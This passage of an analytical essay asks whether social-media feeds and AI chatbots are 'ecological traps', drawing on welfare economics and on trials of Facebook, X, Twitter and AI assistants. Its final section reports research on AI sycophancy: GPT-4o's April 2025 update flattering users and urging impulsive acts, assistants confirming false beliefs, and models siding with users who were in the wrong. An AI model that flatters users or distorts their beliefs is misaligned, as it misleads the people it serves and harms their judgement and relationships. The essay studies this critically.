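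Towns may be another case of this kind. *What do we know (and need to know) about the role of urban habitats* (2021), a meta-analysis of 38 papers on 29 species, concluded that urban habitats are more often safe sites than traps. The results varied widely and seem to have depended partly on how researchers measured preference and fitness.

### Why heavy use does not show preference

Of the 45 papers Robertson and Hutto reviewed, 18 treated crowding as a sign of preference. Robertson and Hutto reject this because animals may crowd into the only places others have left them, like the young geese on farmland. They define preference as the likelihood that an animal will choose something when other options are available, and they add that the animal must be able to detect those options. Five other studies used artificial nests to measure how often predators struck in different places. No bird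 had chosen those sites, so the studies could not compare losses with preference.

Time spent on an app is a measure of crowding, which may not reflect preference. Suppose a phone comes with a news feed installed and most owners use it every day. They may prefer it to any other feed, or they may never have seen another. To find out, the manufacturer could install feed A on a random half of new phones and feed B on the rest. If most owners use whichever feed came with their phone, heavy use of A is no evidence that they prefer A to B.

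Ecologists can't always run such experiments either. Courtois, Garant and colleagues (2021), in *Nonideal nest box selection by tree swallows breeding in farmlands*, monitored 400 nest boxes on 40 Canadian farms for ten years. They considered a choice experiment ideal but unrealistic on that scale, so they inferred preference from which boxes the swallows used and how early they moved in. The swallows favoured farms with many house sparrows, their main competitors for boxes, even though they sometimes bred less successfully there. They also favoured farms with more insects in spring, but this made no difference to their breeding success, so that preference alone would not have revealed a trap.

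Robertson and Hutto list other indirect signs of preference, some of which have rough equivalents for apps. Dominant animals get first pick of habitat, so they probably prefer the places they occupy. People with plenty of friends, money and free time have the widest choice of how to spend an evening, so if they still open the feed, they probably prefer it. Animals also tend to return to preferred habitats, and their numbers there stay steady from year to year, while less preferred habitats fill up only when the preferred ones are full. Someone who scrolls only while waiting for a bus is using the feed like a less preferred habitat. Because each sign has other possible explanations, Robertson and Hutto recommend combining several.

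The price people put on an app may depend on how they are asked. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. Students who chose between receiving a mug and receiving money valued it at a median of $3.12, while those who had already been given the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. Similarly, users may demand much more to give up an app than they would pay to acquire it.

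### Several currencies instead of one

Biologists often have trouble estimating fitness, but they broadly agree on what they are trying to estimate. A habitat that harms an animal at one stage of life may make up for it at another, so in theory a researcher should follow the whole life cycle. Only one of the 45 papers Robertson and Hutto reviewed covered both adult survival and breeding success. More data would help biologists estimate fitness, but it would not settle what makes a person's life go well, because people disagree about what to measure.

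Philosophers usually group theories of welfare into three families. In the first, welfare is *experienced wellbeing*, or how good or bad a person feels over time. Critics reply that someone whose friends secretly despise them is missing something, however cheerful they feel. In the second, welfare is a person getting what they prefer, usually what they would prefer if they knew the facts and had thought about them. In the third, some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good for people whether or not they want them. The obvious worry about these *objective goods* is who decides which things count.

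These accounts often agree, since friendship is pleasant and most people want it, but they can disagree. Suppose Nadia, who lives alone, spends an hour every night talking to a companion chatbot. She could instead phone friends who would be glad to hear from her. She enjoys the chatbot more than the calls, and her mood during the rest of the day is the same either way. When she is shown a record of her year, she says she would rather have spent most of those evenings talking to friends, two of whom she has lost touch with.

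| Measure of welfare | What it compares | Is the chatbot a trap? |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced wellbeing | How Nadia feels, added up over the year | No, because she feels better with it |
| Reflective preferences | What she would choose knowing how the year went | Yes, because she would choose the calls |
| Objective goods | Friendship, knowledge, health and so on | Yes, if the lost friendships outweigh whatever she gained |

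Small changes to the story would change these answers. If Nadia looked at the same record and was content with it, the second answer would become no, though someone who counts friendship as an objective good might still say yes. If losing touch with her friends made her lonely in the second year, even the first answer could change. And if the chatbot had persuaded her to see a doctor about a serious symptom, then on the third measure the gain in health might outweigh the lost friendships.

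### Which of a person's choices counts?

Many economists avoid choosing among theories of the good life by relying on revealed preference, which works as long as a person's choices are consistent. Nadia's choices are inconsistent, because she puts the phone calls in her diary when she plans her week on Sunday morning but opens the chatbot at nine in the evening.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule for such cases. They describe each choice by the options available and the circumstances that might sway it, such as the time of day, the order of the options or the prominence of a default. One option is *unambiguously chosen* over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. Under this rule, if Nadia picked the calls both in the evening and on Sunday, the calls would be better for her. Since she picks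 differently at different times, the rule leaves the question open.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never produces a circular ranking, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, even when the person's choices are circular. It also never overrules a choice. This second property matters for ecological traps, which Bernheim and Rangel don't discuss. If everything Nadia chooses counts as evidence of what is good for her, then nothing she chooses can be unambiguously worse for her than an available alternative, and a severe trap is impossible by definition. Finding one using choices alone therefore requires disregarding some of them.

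They allow this when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, perhaps because she wasn't paying attention, forecast the consequences wrongly or learned too slowly from experience. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, which isn't evidence that they want to be run over. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a *mistake* if the person made it under such a misunderstanding and her better-informed choices contradict it. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that drug-related cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, and that welfare judgements should therefore rely on choices made away from those cues, such as commitments made in advance.

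By this standard, the user in the previous section who thought a feed was much less moreish than it was made a mistake in opening it, while the user who knew how many unwanted posts to expect did not. For Nadia, the answer depends on what she believes at nine o'clock. If she always expects to talk for ten minutes and talks for an hour, there is a reason to disregard the evening choice. But if she knows exactly how the evening will go, both choices count and they still conflict.

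If we ask Nadia on Sunday morning which choice should count, her answer is another Sunday-morning choice. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice made at a distance can't show that choices made at a distance are the better guide. Some people would trust such a choice because temptation is absent, and others would distrust it because only someone in the middle of an experience can fully appreciate the experience.

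Infante and colleagues take this doubt further by criticising what they call *preference purification*, the attempt to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. They find it in the work of Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudges", and of the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They argue that this approach pictures each person as an *inner rational agent* inside a faulty psychological shell, and treats that agent's preferences as decisive without any psychological evidence that the agent exists.

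In their example, Joe takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. His imagined counterpart, SuperReasoner, has the same feelings but makes no errors. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but he may still find that nothing in this information makes either one better overall. If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does. Joe may therefore have no true preference for the cafeteria manager to follow when arranging the counter.

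An experiment with office snacks illustrates the same difficulty. Infante and colleagues report that workers choosing a snack to receive a week later were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungry. This held whatever time of day the snack was due to arrive. Hunger when choosing seems a poor reason to want a chocolate bar next week. But the experiment can't show that an apple would have been the right choice, since people who have just had lunch may underestimate how hungry they will be. Nadia, rested and busy on a Sunday morning, may likewise underestimate how lonely she will be at nine.

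The dispute continues. *The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without the inner agent, by asking whether a person's attitudes fit together instead of how an ideal reasoner would have reached them. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives the criticism. Bernheim also answers the criticism in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021). Sugden maintains it and holds that people's opportunities take priority over their welfare. On his view, the first question about Nadia would presumably be whether she is free to phone her friends, and she is.

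For ecological traps, the objection is strongest where nobody has a false belief, just as Joe isn't wrong about the cake. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are fairly clear mistakes, such as a household paying more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. A user who thinks a feed takes ten minutes of their evening when it takes an hour has made an error that can be checked by timing it. Correcting the error wouldn't always change the choice, but if it did, the case for calling the feed a trap would not depend on an inner agent.

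Measuring happiness directly doesn't avoid the dispute. Bernheim argues that measures of wellbeing also have serious conceptual difficulties. Infante and colleagues add a practical problem, which is that people asked how satisfied they are with life give extra weight to whatever is on their minds. People may therefore answer differently after ten questions about loneliness than after ten questions about work.

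### A test for people

Robertson and Hutto's criteria suggest an experiment that would be hard to run on swallows but is quite possible with people. The version here extends their work, and they did not propose it.

Researchers first ask a large group of people to choose between a companion chatbot and a real alternative, such as a weekly group activity plus help in keeping up with friends. They describe both, make them equally easy to start and preselect neither. So that the choice matters, they promise that one participant in ten will get what they picked and that a lottery will decide what the rest get. They ask people in the evening, when they would normally make this decision, and again on another day at a different time. People who change their minds are in Nadia's position, and the researchers should report them separately. If the group splits evenly, the researchers can offer a small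 payment for switching to find out whether people are nearly indifferent or have strong and opposite preferences.

The lottery then assigns people to the chatbot or the alternative regardless of what they picked, and the researchers compare how they fare. The most important comparison is among people who picked the chatbot. If those assigned to it do worse than those assigned to the alternative, the chatbot is a severe trap for that group.

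An average over all participants can't replace this comparison. Suppose 60% pick the chatbot and 40% pick the alternative. The table shows two imaginary results for the chatbot's effect on life satisfaction compared with the alternative, in points on a ten-point scale.

| | People who picked the chatbot (60%) | People who picked the alternative (40%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | +0.4 | −0.9 | −0.12 |
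| Second result | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.06 |

In the first case, the chatbot does harm on average, but it isn't a trap, because the people who want it benefit and the people it would hurt stay away. In the second case, it helps on average but is a trap for the 60% who want it, while the other 40% avoid it even though it would help them. A trial that only assigned people to use or not use the chatbot would get both cases wrong because it wouldn't measure who wants to use it. Many bird studies have the same gap, since they measured breeding success without measuring preference.

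The researchers also have to say in advance which measure of welfare will decide the result. Otherwise, as Nadia's story shows, someone who recorded mood, regret and friendships could easily find evidence of a trap in one of them afterwards. The researchers can publish all three if they have said beforehand which claim each would support. They should ask about life in general before mentioning the chatbot, so that the survey doesn't draw people's attention to it.

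The alternative has to be something participants could really have, and it has to be the same in the choice and in the lottery. A chatbot may well do less for people than a devoted friend, but that comparison is irrelevant for someone who has no such friend. If their only other option is an evening alone with the television, the researchers should compare the chatbot with that. If they would do even worse with the television, the chatbot hasn't trapped them, even though they are badly off.

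Finally, the experiment has to last long enough for the harm to appear. The ducks on Miquelon Lake were doing well until their eggs hatched, and the Oregon butterflies laid their eggs before the flood. Short trials with people can mislead in both directions. A new chatbot may be fun for two weeks and then tedious, while people who give one up may miss it at first and later be glad they stopped. The right length depends on the harm, since lost sleep should be visible within days but a friendship can take a year to lapse.

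## Do recommendation feeds meet the test?

None of the main experiments on feeds follows that design in full, but several include parts of it. Feeds are a trap only if users prefer them to something better that they could have instead. The experiments bear on this claim and on two others that people often confuse with it when they argue about social media: that feeds show users posts they say they don't want, and that using a feed lowers wellbeing.

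There is fair evidence that Twitter's ranking showed people political posts they did not want, and that adults who left Facebook for a few weeks felt slightly better on average. None of the experiments establishes the claim about preference, though the Facebook trials come close.

### Changing the ranking

The most direct way to test a ranking system is to replace it. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, did this on Facebook, X and Reddit for 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the first few dozen posts in each feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted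 insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political leanings.

The alternatives had no detectable effect on wellbeing, which the survey measured with questions such as how often people had felt cheerful or woken up rested. They made people's experience of the platforms slightly worse. Stray and colleagues combined answers about meaningful connections, useful information and upsetting or harmful posts into one index, which fell by 0.038 standard deviations. A fall of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to a position with about 48.5% of people below them. Most of the fall came from the news ranking and from another ranking that replaced political posts with posts that defied party stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suspect that these two pushed out posts people valued.

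If the platforms' own rankings were traps compared with these five, people should have done better after the change, and they did not. But the researchers had designed four of the five to reduce hostility between political parties and the fifth to teach people more about the news. Hostility fell a little, by 0.027 SD. The trial didn't include a ranking built to improve people's lives, which might have done so. It also didn't cover phones, where most social media use takes place.

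Time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly under the alternative rankings, but time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day. So X's existing ranking was apparently neither the most engaging nor the most useful one available.

Another trial on X comes closer to the test for a trap, because the researchers knew which feed each person had been using beforehand. In the summer of 2023, X users could switch between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to one of these feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In the final sample of 4,965 people, 76% had been on the algorithmic feed and 24% on the chronological one.

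The relevant group for testing whether the feed is a trap is people who were already on the algorithmic feed. Those who had to switch to the chronological feed scored 0.010 SD higher on an index of *low* wellbeing, based on life satisfaction, than those who stayed, so they did slightly worse. The reported P value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.05, so the true effect could easily be zero, and switching the algorithm off seems unlikely to improve wellbeing by more than about 0.03 SD. Switching it on for users of the chronological feed had no clear effect on wellbeing either, although it increased their engagement by 0.14 SD and moved their views on policy and current news in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD.

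X's algorithmic feed may therefore be like the Montana crop fields where thick-billed longspurs nested, which looked like a trap until researchers counted the young. This comparison calls for caution because the algorithmic feed was the default, so many of the 76% may never have considered the other one. Switching the algorithm off also does not undo all its effects. Gauthier and colleagues found that it led people to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then showed up in their chronological feeds too.

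An algorithm also affects people who never use it. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages, so people who post learn what will spread, and this gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone. A chronological feed on X is full of posts by people who have learned what X's algorithm rewards, so comparing it with the algorithmic feed could miss any harm the algorithm does by changing what people post.

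### What users say about the posts they see

Wellbeing may respond slowly, if at all, to a change in ranking, but people can say straight away whether they wanted to see a post. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about roughly 20 posts each. Half were the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them, and half were the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. The researchers mixed the two sets and asked users whether they wanted to see posts like each one on Twitter.

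On Twitter in early 2023, people rated the posts picked by the engagement ranking slightly higher overall, by 0.06 SD, but rated the political posts it picked lower, by 0.18 SD. The common complaint that feeds show people what they don't want therefore held for political posts but not for the feed as a whole.

The posts chosen by the ranking also expressed more anger than the most recent posts (by 0.47 SD) and left readers angrier (by 0.27 SD). But they also left readers a little happier (by 0.12 SD), and a little sadder and more anxious. The survey measured reactions to single posts, so we can infer little from it about how either feed would affect someone over a week.

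Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten posts that each person had said they most wanted, out of the 20 or so they had been shown. This feed was less angry and less partisan because it contained fewer posts from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. It contained about as much hostility towards the other side. The researchers caution that they could choose only from those posts, and that Twitter had selected about half of them for engagement. With a bigger pool, readers might have found civil posts by opponents that they were glad to see.

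Yet people spent more time on Twitter with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. For political posts, then, people's behaviour differs from their stated preferences. This isn't enough to make the feed a trap, because a user who comes for the jokes and the football may think it worthwhile despite the political rows.

### Leaving altogether

The largest effects on wellbeing, though still small, come from experiments in which people stop using a service. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, ran the biggest of these experiments before the 2020 US presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off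 for just the first week, so that everyone deactivated an account and the groups differed only in how long they stayed away. Meta helped to run the trials but could not block the results.

At the end, participants said how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 SD, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.09. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, but that result did not pass the researchers' threshold after they corrected for the number of outcomes tested. The journal version, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), has the same estimates.

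An effect of 0.060 SD would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change was about equivalent to 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average, so leaving Facebook did about a fifth as much. That is a reasonable benefit for something that doesn't require a therapist, but it is much smaller than the harm many critics describe.

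An earlier trial found a somewhat larger gain. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, had Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. People who left said they watched more television alone and spent more time with friends and family. They also became less politically polarised and knew less about the news. Across all seven earlier trials of at least a week away from social media, the average effect was 0.11 SD, but most of the trials were small and their estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.47.

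An obvious objection to using these trials as evidence about engagement ranking is that someone who leaves Facebook gives up not only the ranking but also birthday reminders, local groups, advertisements and photos of their cousins. The trials don't show which of these was lowering people's mood. A chronological Facebook might have lowered it too.

In 2020, Allcott and colleagues tracked some participants' phones and found that those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on their phones overall. About three-quarters of the time went to other apps, including Instagram. People who left Instagram spent essentially all of that time on other apps. The trial therefore largely compared one app with several others, many of which also have feeds. Someone who spent the time with friends might gain more, but the trial measured the alternatives people actually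 chose.

Together with the trials on X, this suggests that a small effect of ranking would be hard to detect. If leaving Facebook entirely improves mood by 0.06 SD, its ranking might account for a third of that, or 0.02 SD. A simple trial would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, although adjusting for how people felt at the start would reduce the number. In Stray and colleagues' trial, only 3,739 people across six groups answered the final survey, so its null result is good evidence against a large effect on wellbeing but not against a tiny one.

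### The argument over averages

Telling people to cut down seems to do even less than paying them to leave. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports on four experiments with more than 870 young adults, in which researchers told some participants to limit their social media use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Their mental health did not improve, but the vast majority went over their limits, so the experiments show more about the effect of being given a limit than of keeping to one.

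The psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2026) says in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health* that time on social media has a predictive value of "basically zero" for young people's mental health once researchers account for things like personality, family and school. Nowak (2026) notes in *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?* that Australia banned younger teenagers from social media without clear evidence that the apps harm most of them.

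Ferguson is right that the correlations are weak, but weak correlations do little to show that social media is safe. Allcott and colleagues ran a randomised trial and also applied the non-experimental methods of most earlier studies to the same participants. Compared with the trial results, the non-experimental estimates were off in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. Unhappy people may use social media more because they are unhappy, or less because they have withdrawn from their friends, so both alarming and reassuring correlations could be misleading.

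Some people can also be doing badly even when the average effect is near zero. In the 2020 trials, women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, more than twice as much as any other group of Instagram users. On Facebook, people over 35 gained more than younger ones, which suggests that social media does not harm only the young. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the differences among the four Instagram groups could be due to chance (P = 0.06). The finding about young women is therefore tentative, but it is a good reason for another trial.

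The average improvement of 0.060 SD could also hide benefits of Facebook, since some of the people who left may have felt worse without it.

### What people want for giving it up

Every user knows they can quit Facebook. Daily use is therefore better evidence of a preference than in the earlier example of a phone with a feed already installed, at least if the alternative is not using Facebook at all. In 2020, about 90% of the control group used the platform on any given day after their week off.

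Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues provide a clearer answer in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, which used real payments to measure how much college students valued TikTok and Instagram. On the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, the apps made students better off, but the total was negative when the researchers included effects on non-users. The Hamilton Project, a policy group in Washington, reports that students valued four weeks of TikTok at $39 even when fewer people on their campus were using it.

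An economist who trusts revealed preference would say that a student who won't give up TikTok for less than $39 is better off with it. The mood surveys suggest the opposite, at least for Facebook. Perhaps people get something from Facebook that questions about happiness and anxiety don't measure, such as the news they stopped hearing about in 2018. People may also ask for too much money to give up a service, as the students did with their coffee mugs. Or they may overestimate what the service does for them, as a trap requires.

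The 2018 trial offers some support for the last explanation. After four weeks off Facebook, people valued it less than before, and their use stayed much lower. If the break taught them what life without Facebook was like, then by Bernheim and Rangel's standard their earlier valuation was partly a mistake. But the break may have weakened a habit without teaching them anything, just as someone who gives up coffee for a month may want it less afterwards. Allcott and colleagues concluded that standard methods may overstate what Facebook is worth to its users, but it could still be worth something to them.

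### How close the trials come

The table sets the experiments against Robertson and Hutto's criteria, with the welfare measure that each one used.

| Options compared | Do people prefer the first, or like both equally? | Does welfare differ? | Do people do worse with what they prefer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms' own rankings or five alternatives | Unknown, because participants had no choice | Wellbeing: no clear difference. Experiences: slightly better with the platforms' own rankings | Not shown |
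| X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one | Unclear: most people used the algorithmic feed, but it was the default | Life satisfaction: no clear difference | Not shown |
| Twitter's engagement ranking or the latest posts | Yes, slightly, going by their ratings, but not for political posts | Unknown beyond reactions to single posts | Not shown |
| Using Facebook or leaving it | Probably, since most stay unless someone pays them | Mood: slightly better after leaving | Perhaps, on average |
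| Using Instagram or leaving it | Probably, for the same reason | Mood: probably slightly better after leaving | Unclear, with young women the likeliest case |
| Social media with or without a daily limit | Unclear, though most people went over the limit | Mental health: no clear difference | Not shown |

Of the cases in the table, Facebook use comes closest to a trap. People generally keep using it unless someone pays them to stop, and those who stop feel slightly better. The alternative is also the same in both findings. People could choose at any time to live without Facebook and fill the time as they liked, and the researchers paid them to do the same thing.

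The trials have not shown that the people who want Facebook are the ones it makes worse off. Suppose half of the participants would give it up for $1 a week and the other half would require $25. The average improvement of 0.060 SD could have come entirely from either group. If it came from the $1 group, Facebook would look like an equal-preference trap for people who hardly care whether they use it, and not a trap for those who really want it. If it came from the $25 group, the case for a severe trap would be much stronger.

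Before enrolling people, Allcott and colleagues (2020) asked what weekly payment they would accept to give up Facebook, so it may be possible to split the results in this way. But they admitted only people who would accept $25 a week or less. Fewer than 7% of those who clicked on the Facebook invitation agreed to the terms and completed enrolment. Many of the others probably lost interest, but anyone who wanted $100 a week was left out. A severe trap would matter most for these people, and the trial didn't measure how they would feel without Facebook.

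## Do AI assistants and companions meet the test?

Someone who leaves Facebook gives up many things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them had been lowering their mood. Chatbots are easier to study because researchers can make one version that agrees with people and another that stays neutral, and keep everything else the same. They can ask people which version they want, and they can also assign versions at random regardless of that choice. Recent studies have done each of these things, but none has done all of them with the same people and followed those people for long.

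A flattering assistant might be a trap compared with a plainer one, and any chatbot might be a trap compared with talking to people. The evidence for the first claim is better but still incomplete.

### Which conversations users approve of

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. They could see only transcripts, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation will distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. It takes three forms:

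- In *reality distortion*, the assistant encourages false beliefs, for example by confirming that a run of coincidences proves the user is under surveillance.
- In *value judgement distortion*, the user hands over a moral judgement, for example by asking whether a partner is "toxic" and accepting the verdict.
- In *action distortion*, the user hands over a decision that depends on their own values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

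Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Sharma and colleagues point out that even a small percentage can mean many cases. At a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion every day.

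Some transcripts showed that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, they had acted against their own values. Some had immediately regretted sending a relative or former partner a message that Claude drafted. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

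Sharma and colleagues measured approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. As mentioned earlier, risky conversations got above-average approval. This was true for moderate or severe risks of each of the three kinds, and for conversations in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. But approval was well below average when the user had acted against their own values or taken on a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs.

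People would respond this way if approval were a failing cue. They like a harmful conversation until they notice the harm, and someone who has just come to believe a conspiracy theory doesn't notice it. But the contrast is partly an effect of the method, because the researchers often recognised the second kind of harm by the user's expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up.

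The ratings also come only from users who chose to give them, and each covers a single conversation, whose consequences may have appeared weeks later. Most importantly, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. A thumbs-up therefore shows that a user approved of an answer, but not that they preferred it to a better one, which a trap would require.

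Sharma and colleagues then tested whether training would reinforce these answers. They selected 360 invented prompts that were likely to lead a model to take over the user's judgement, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 answers to each, and let a preference model pick the best. The share of disempowering answers among its picks hardly changed as it had more answers to choose from. The share would have risen if the preference model favoured them. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it did better than raw user approval would have done, but it gave no protection against disempowering answers.

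### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one well-known case, user ratings helped make a product worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

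The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the company's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update based on the users' response and later called that the wrong decision.

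The episode shows that a company can mistake a more appealing assistant for a better one. OpenAI didn't measure whether the users who liked the update were worse off with it, so the episode isn't evidence that they were. Many people also noticed the flattery within days and complained, so the update would not have worked well as a trap.

Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, mention that many users publicly asked OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o after the company launched GPT-5. Their study suggests that these users may have had a better reason than missing its flattery. The researchers took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum on self-discipline and showed raters four replies to each, without saying who had written them. Two came from GPT-4o and GPT-5, and two were popular human replies. The raters, who included teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, ranked both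 models above even the top-voted human reply, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. They also rated GPT-4o above GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy. None of the raters had to follow the advice, so their ratings show how good it looked to experienced outsiders, but they also had no reason to enjoy flattery aimed at someone else.

### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models were also tested on 2,000 Reddit posts describing a quarrel, all from people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. They sided with the poster in 51% of cases. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

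Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Compared with the non-sycophantic group, those who used the sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again.

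People preferred the assistant that appeared to make them behave worse, which resembles a trap, but the experiment does not show that this assistant left them worse off. According to the preprint, the other assistant was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from people doubting themselves under attack and disliking the attacker. The experiment also did not establish who had been right in these quarrels, and a person persuaded to apologise to an unreasonable flatmate is not obviously better off. It measured intentions straight after the chat, with no follow-up on how the quarrels ended.

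A smaller finding in the preprint is more relevant to traps. When participants described their assistant in their own words, those with the sycophantic version called it objective or fair about as often as those with the critical one. People often ask for advice because they want an outside opinion. If they can't tell an outside opinion from their own repeated back to them, how objective an assistant seems is a poor guide to how useful it is.

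Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They also used GPT-4o, but tested a sycophantic version against a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Because the model tends to agree with people even when not asked to, they ran the neutral version's answers through a second step that removed any leftover affirmation. A third version challenged the user's views.

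In one experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions about a personal problem, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version, well above the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

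In another experiment, 1,364 people either had no AI conversations or discussed personal problems with one of the three versions in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose problems where the person might be about to do something unwise, such as dropping a friend or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one made people feel better after each session and more inclined to follow its advice. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups did not differ in general mood or in time spent with other people.

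Ibrahim and colleagues think that friends and family seemed worse in comparison with the sycophantic AI. With the neutral assistant, people felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI, but with the sycophantic one the gap was only 0.13. A single conversation may be enough to start this process. In a third experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic version expected it to take more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them, and felt less need to discuss the problem further.

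Ibrahim and colleagues found no evidence for another possible explanation, that flattery turns people against whoever they have quarrelled with. In their test of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version did not increase blame or make people worse at seeing the other side, compared with the neutral version. This also casts some doubt on how much of Cheng and colleagues' effect was due to flattery, although the two teams did not measure quite the same things.

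The choice experiment and the three-week trial together are the closest that research on AI comes to showing a severe trap. Most people in the experiment preferred the sycophantic version, and people assigned to use it in the trial were slightly less satisfied with their social lives. However, the two studies had different participants, so they don't show whether the version harmed the people who would have chosen it. If the average loss of 0.19 points fell entirely on the 54.6% who would have chosen it, each of them lost about 0.35 points and it is a trap for them. If the loss fell entirely on the rest, the version harmed only people who would have avoided it. The researchers had also listed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. Someone who cares mainly about mood would find no trap in these results.

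### Chosen and assigned support

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that recorded people's preferences before assigning them a partner. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to share it with an AI or a human stranger. About two-thirds chose the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to an AI or a stranger, told them which, and let them exchange messages for five minutes. Both the AI and the stranger had instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

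The table shows how many points higher people rated the conversation when they talked to the AI instead of a stranger. The figures combine both experiments, which had 944 people in total.

| Rating | People who had chosen the AI | People who had chosen a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.72 higher | No clear difference |
| Enjoyment | 1.09 higher | No clear difference |
| Wish to continue | 1.15 higher | No clear difference |
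| Satisfaction | 1.22 higher | 0.52 higher |

If these ratings measure welfare, the AI was the opposite of a trap, because the people who wanted it benefited most from it.

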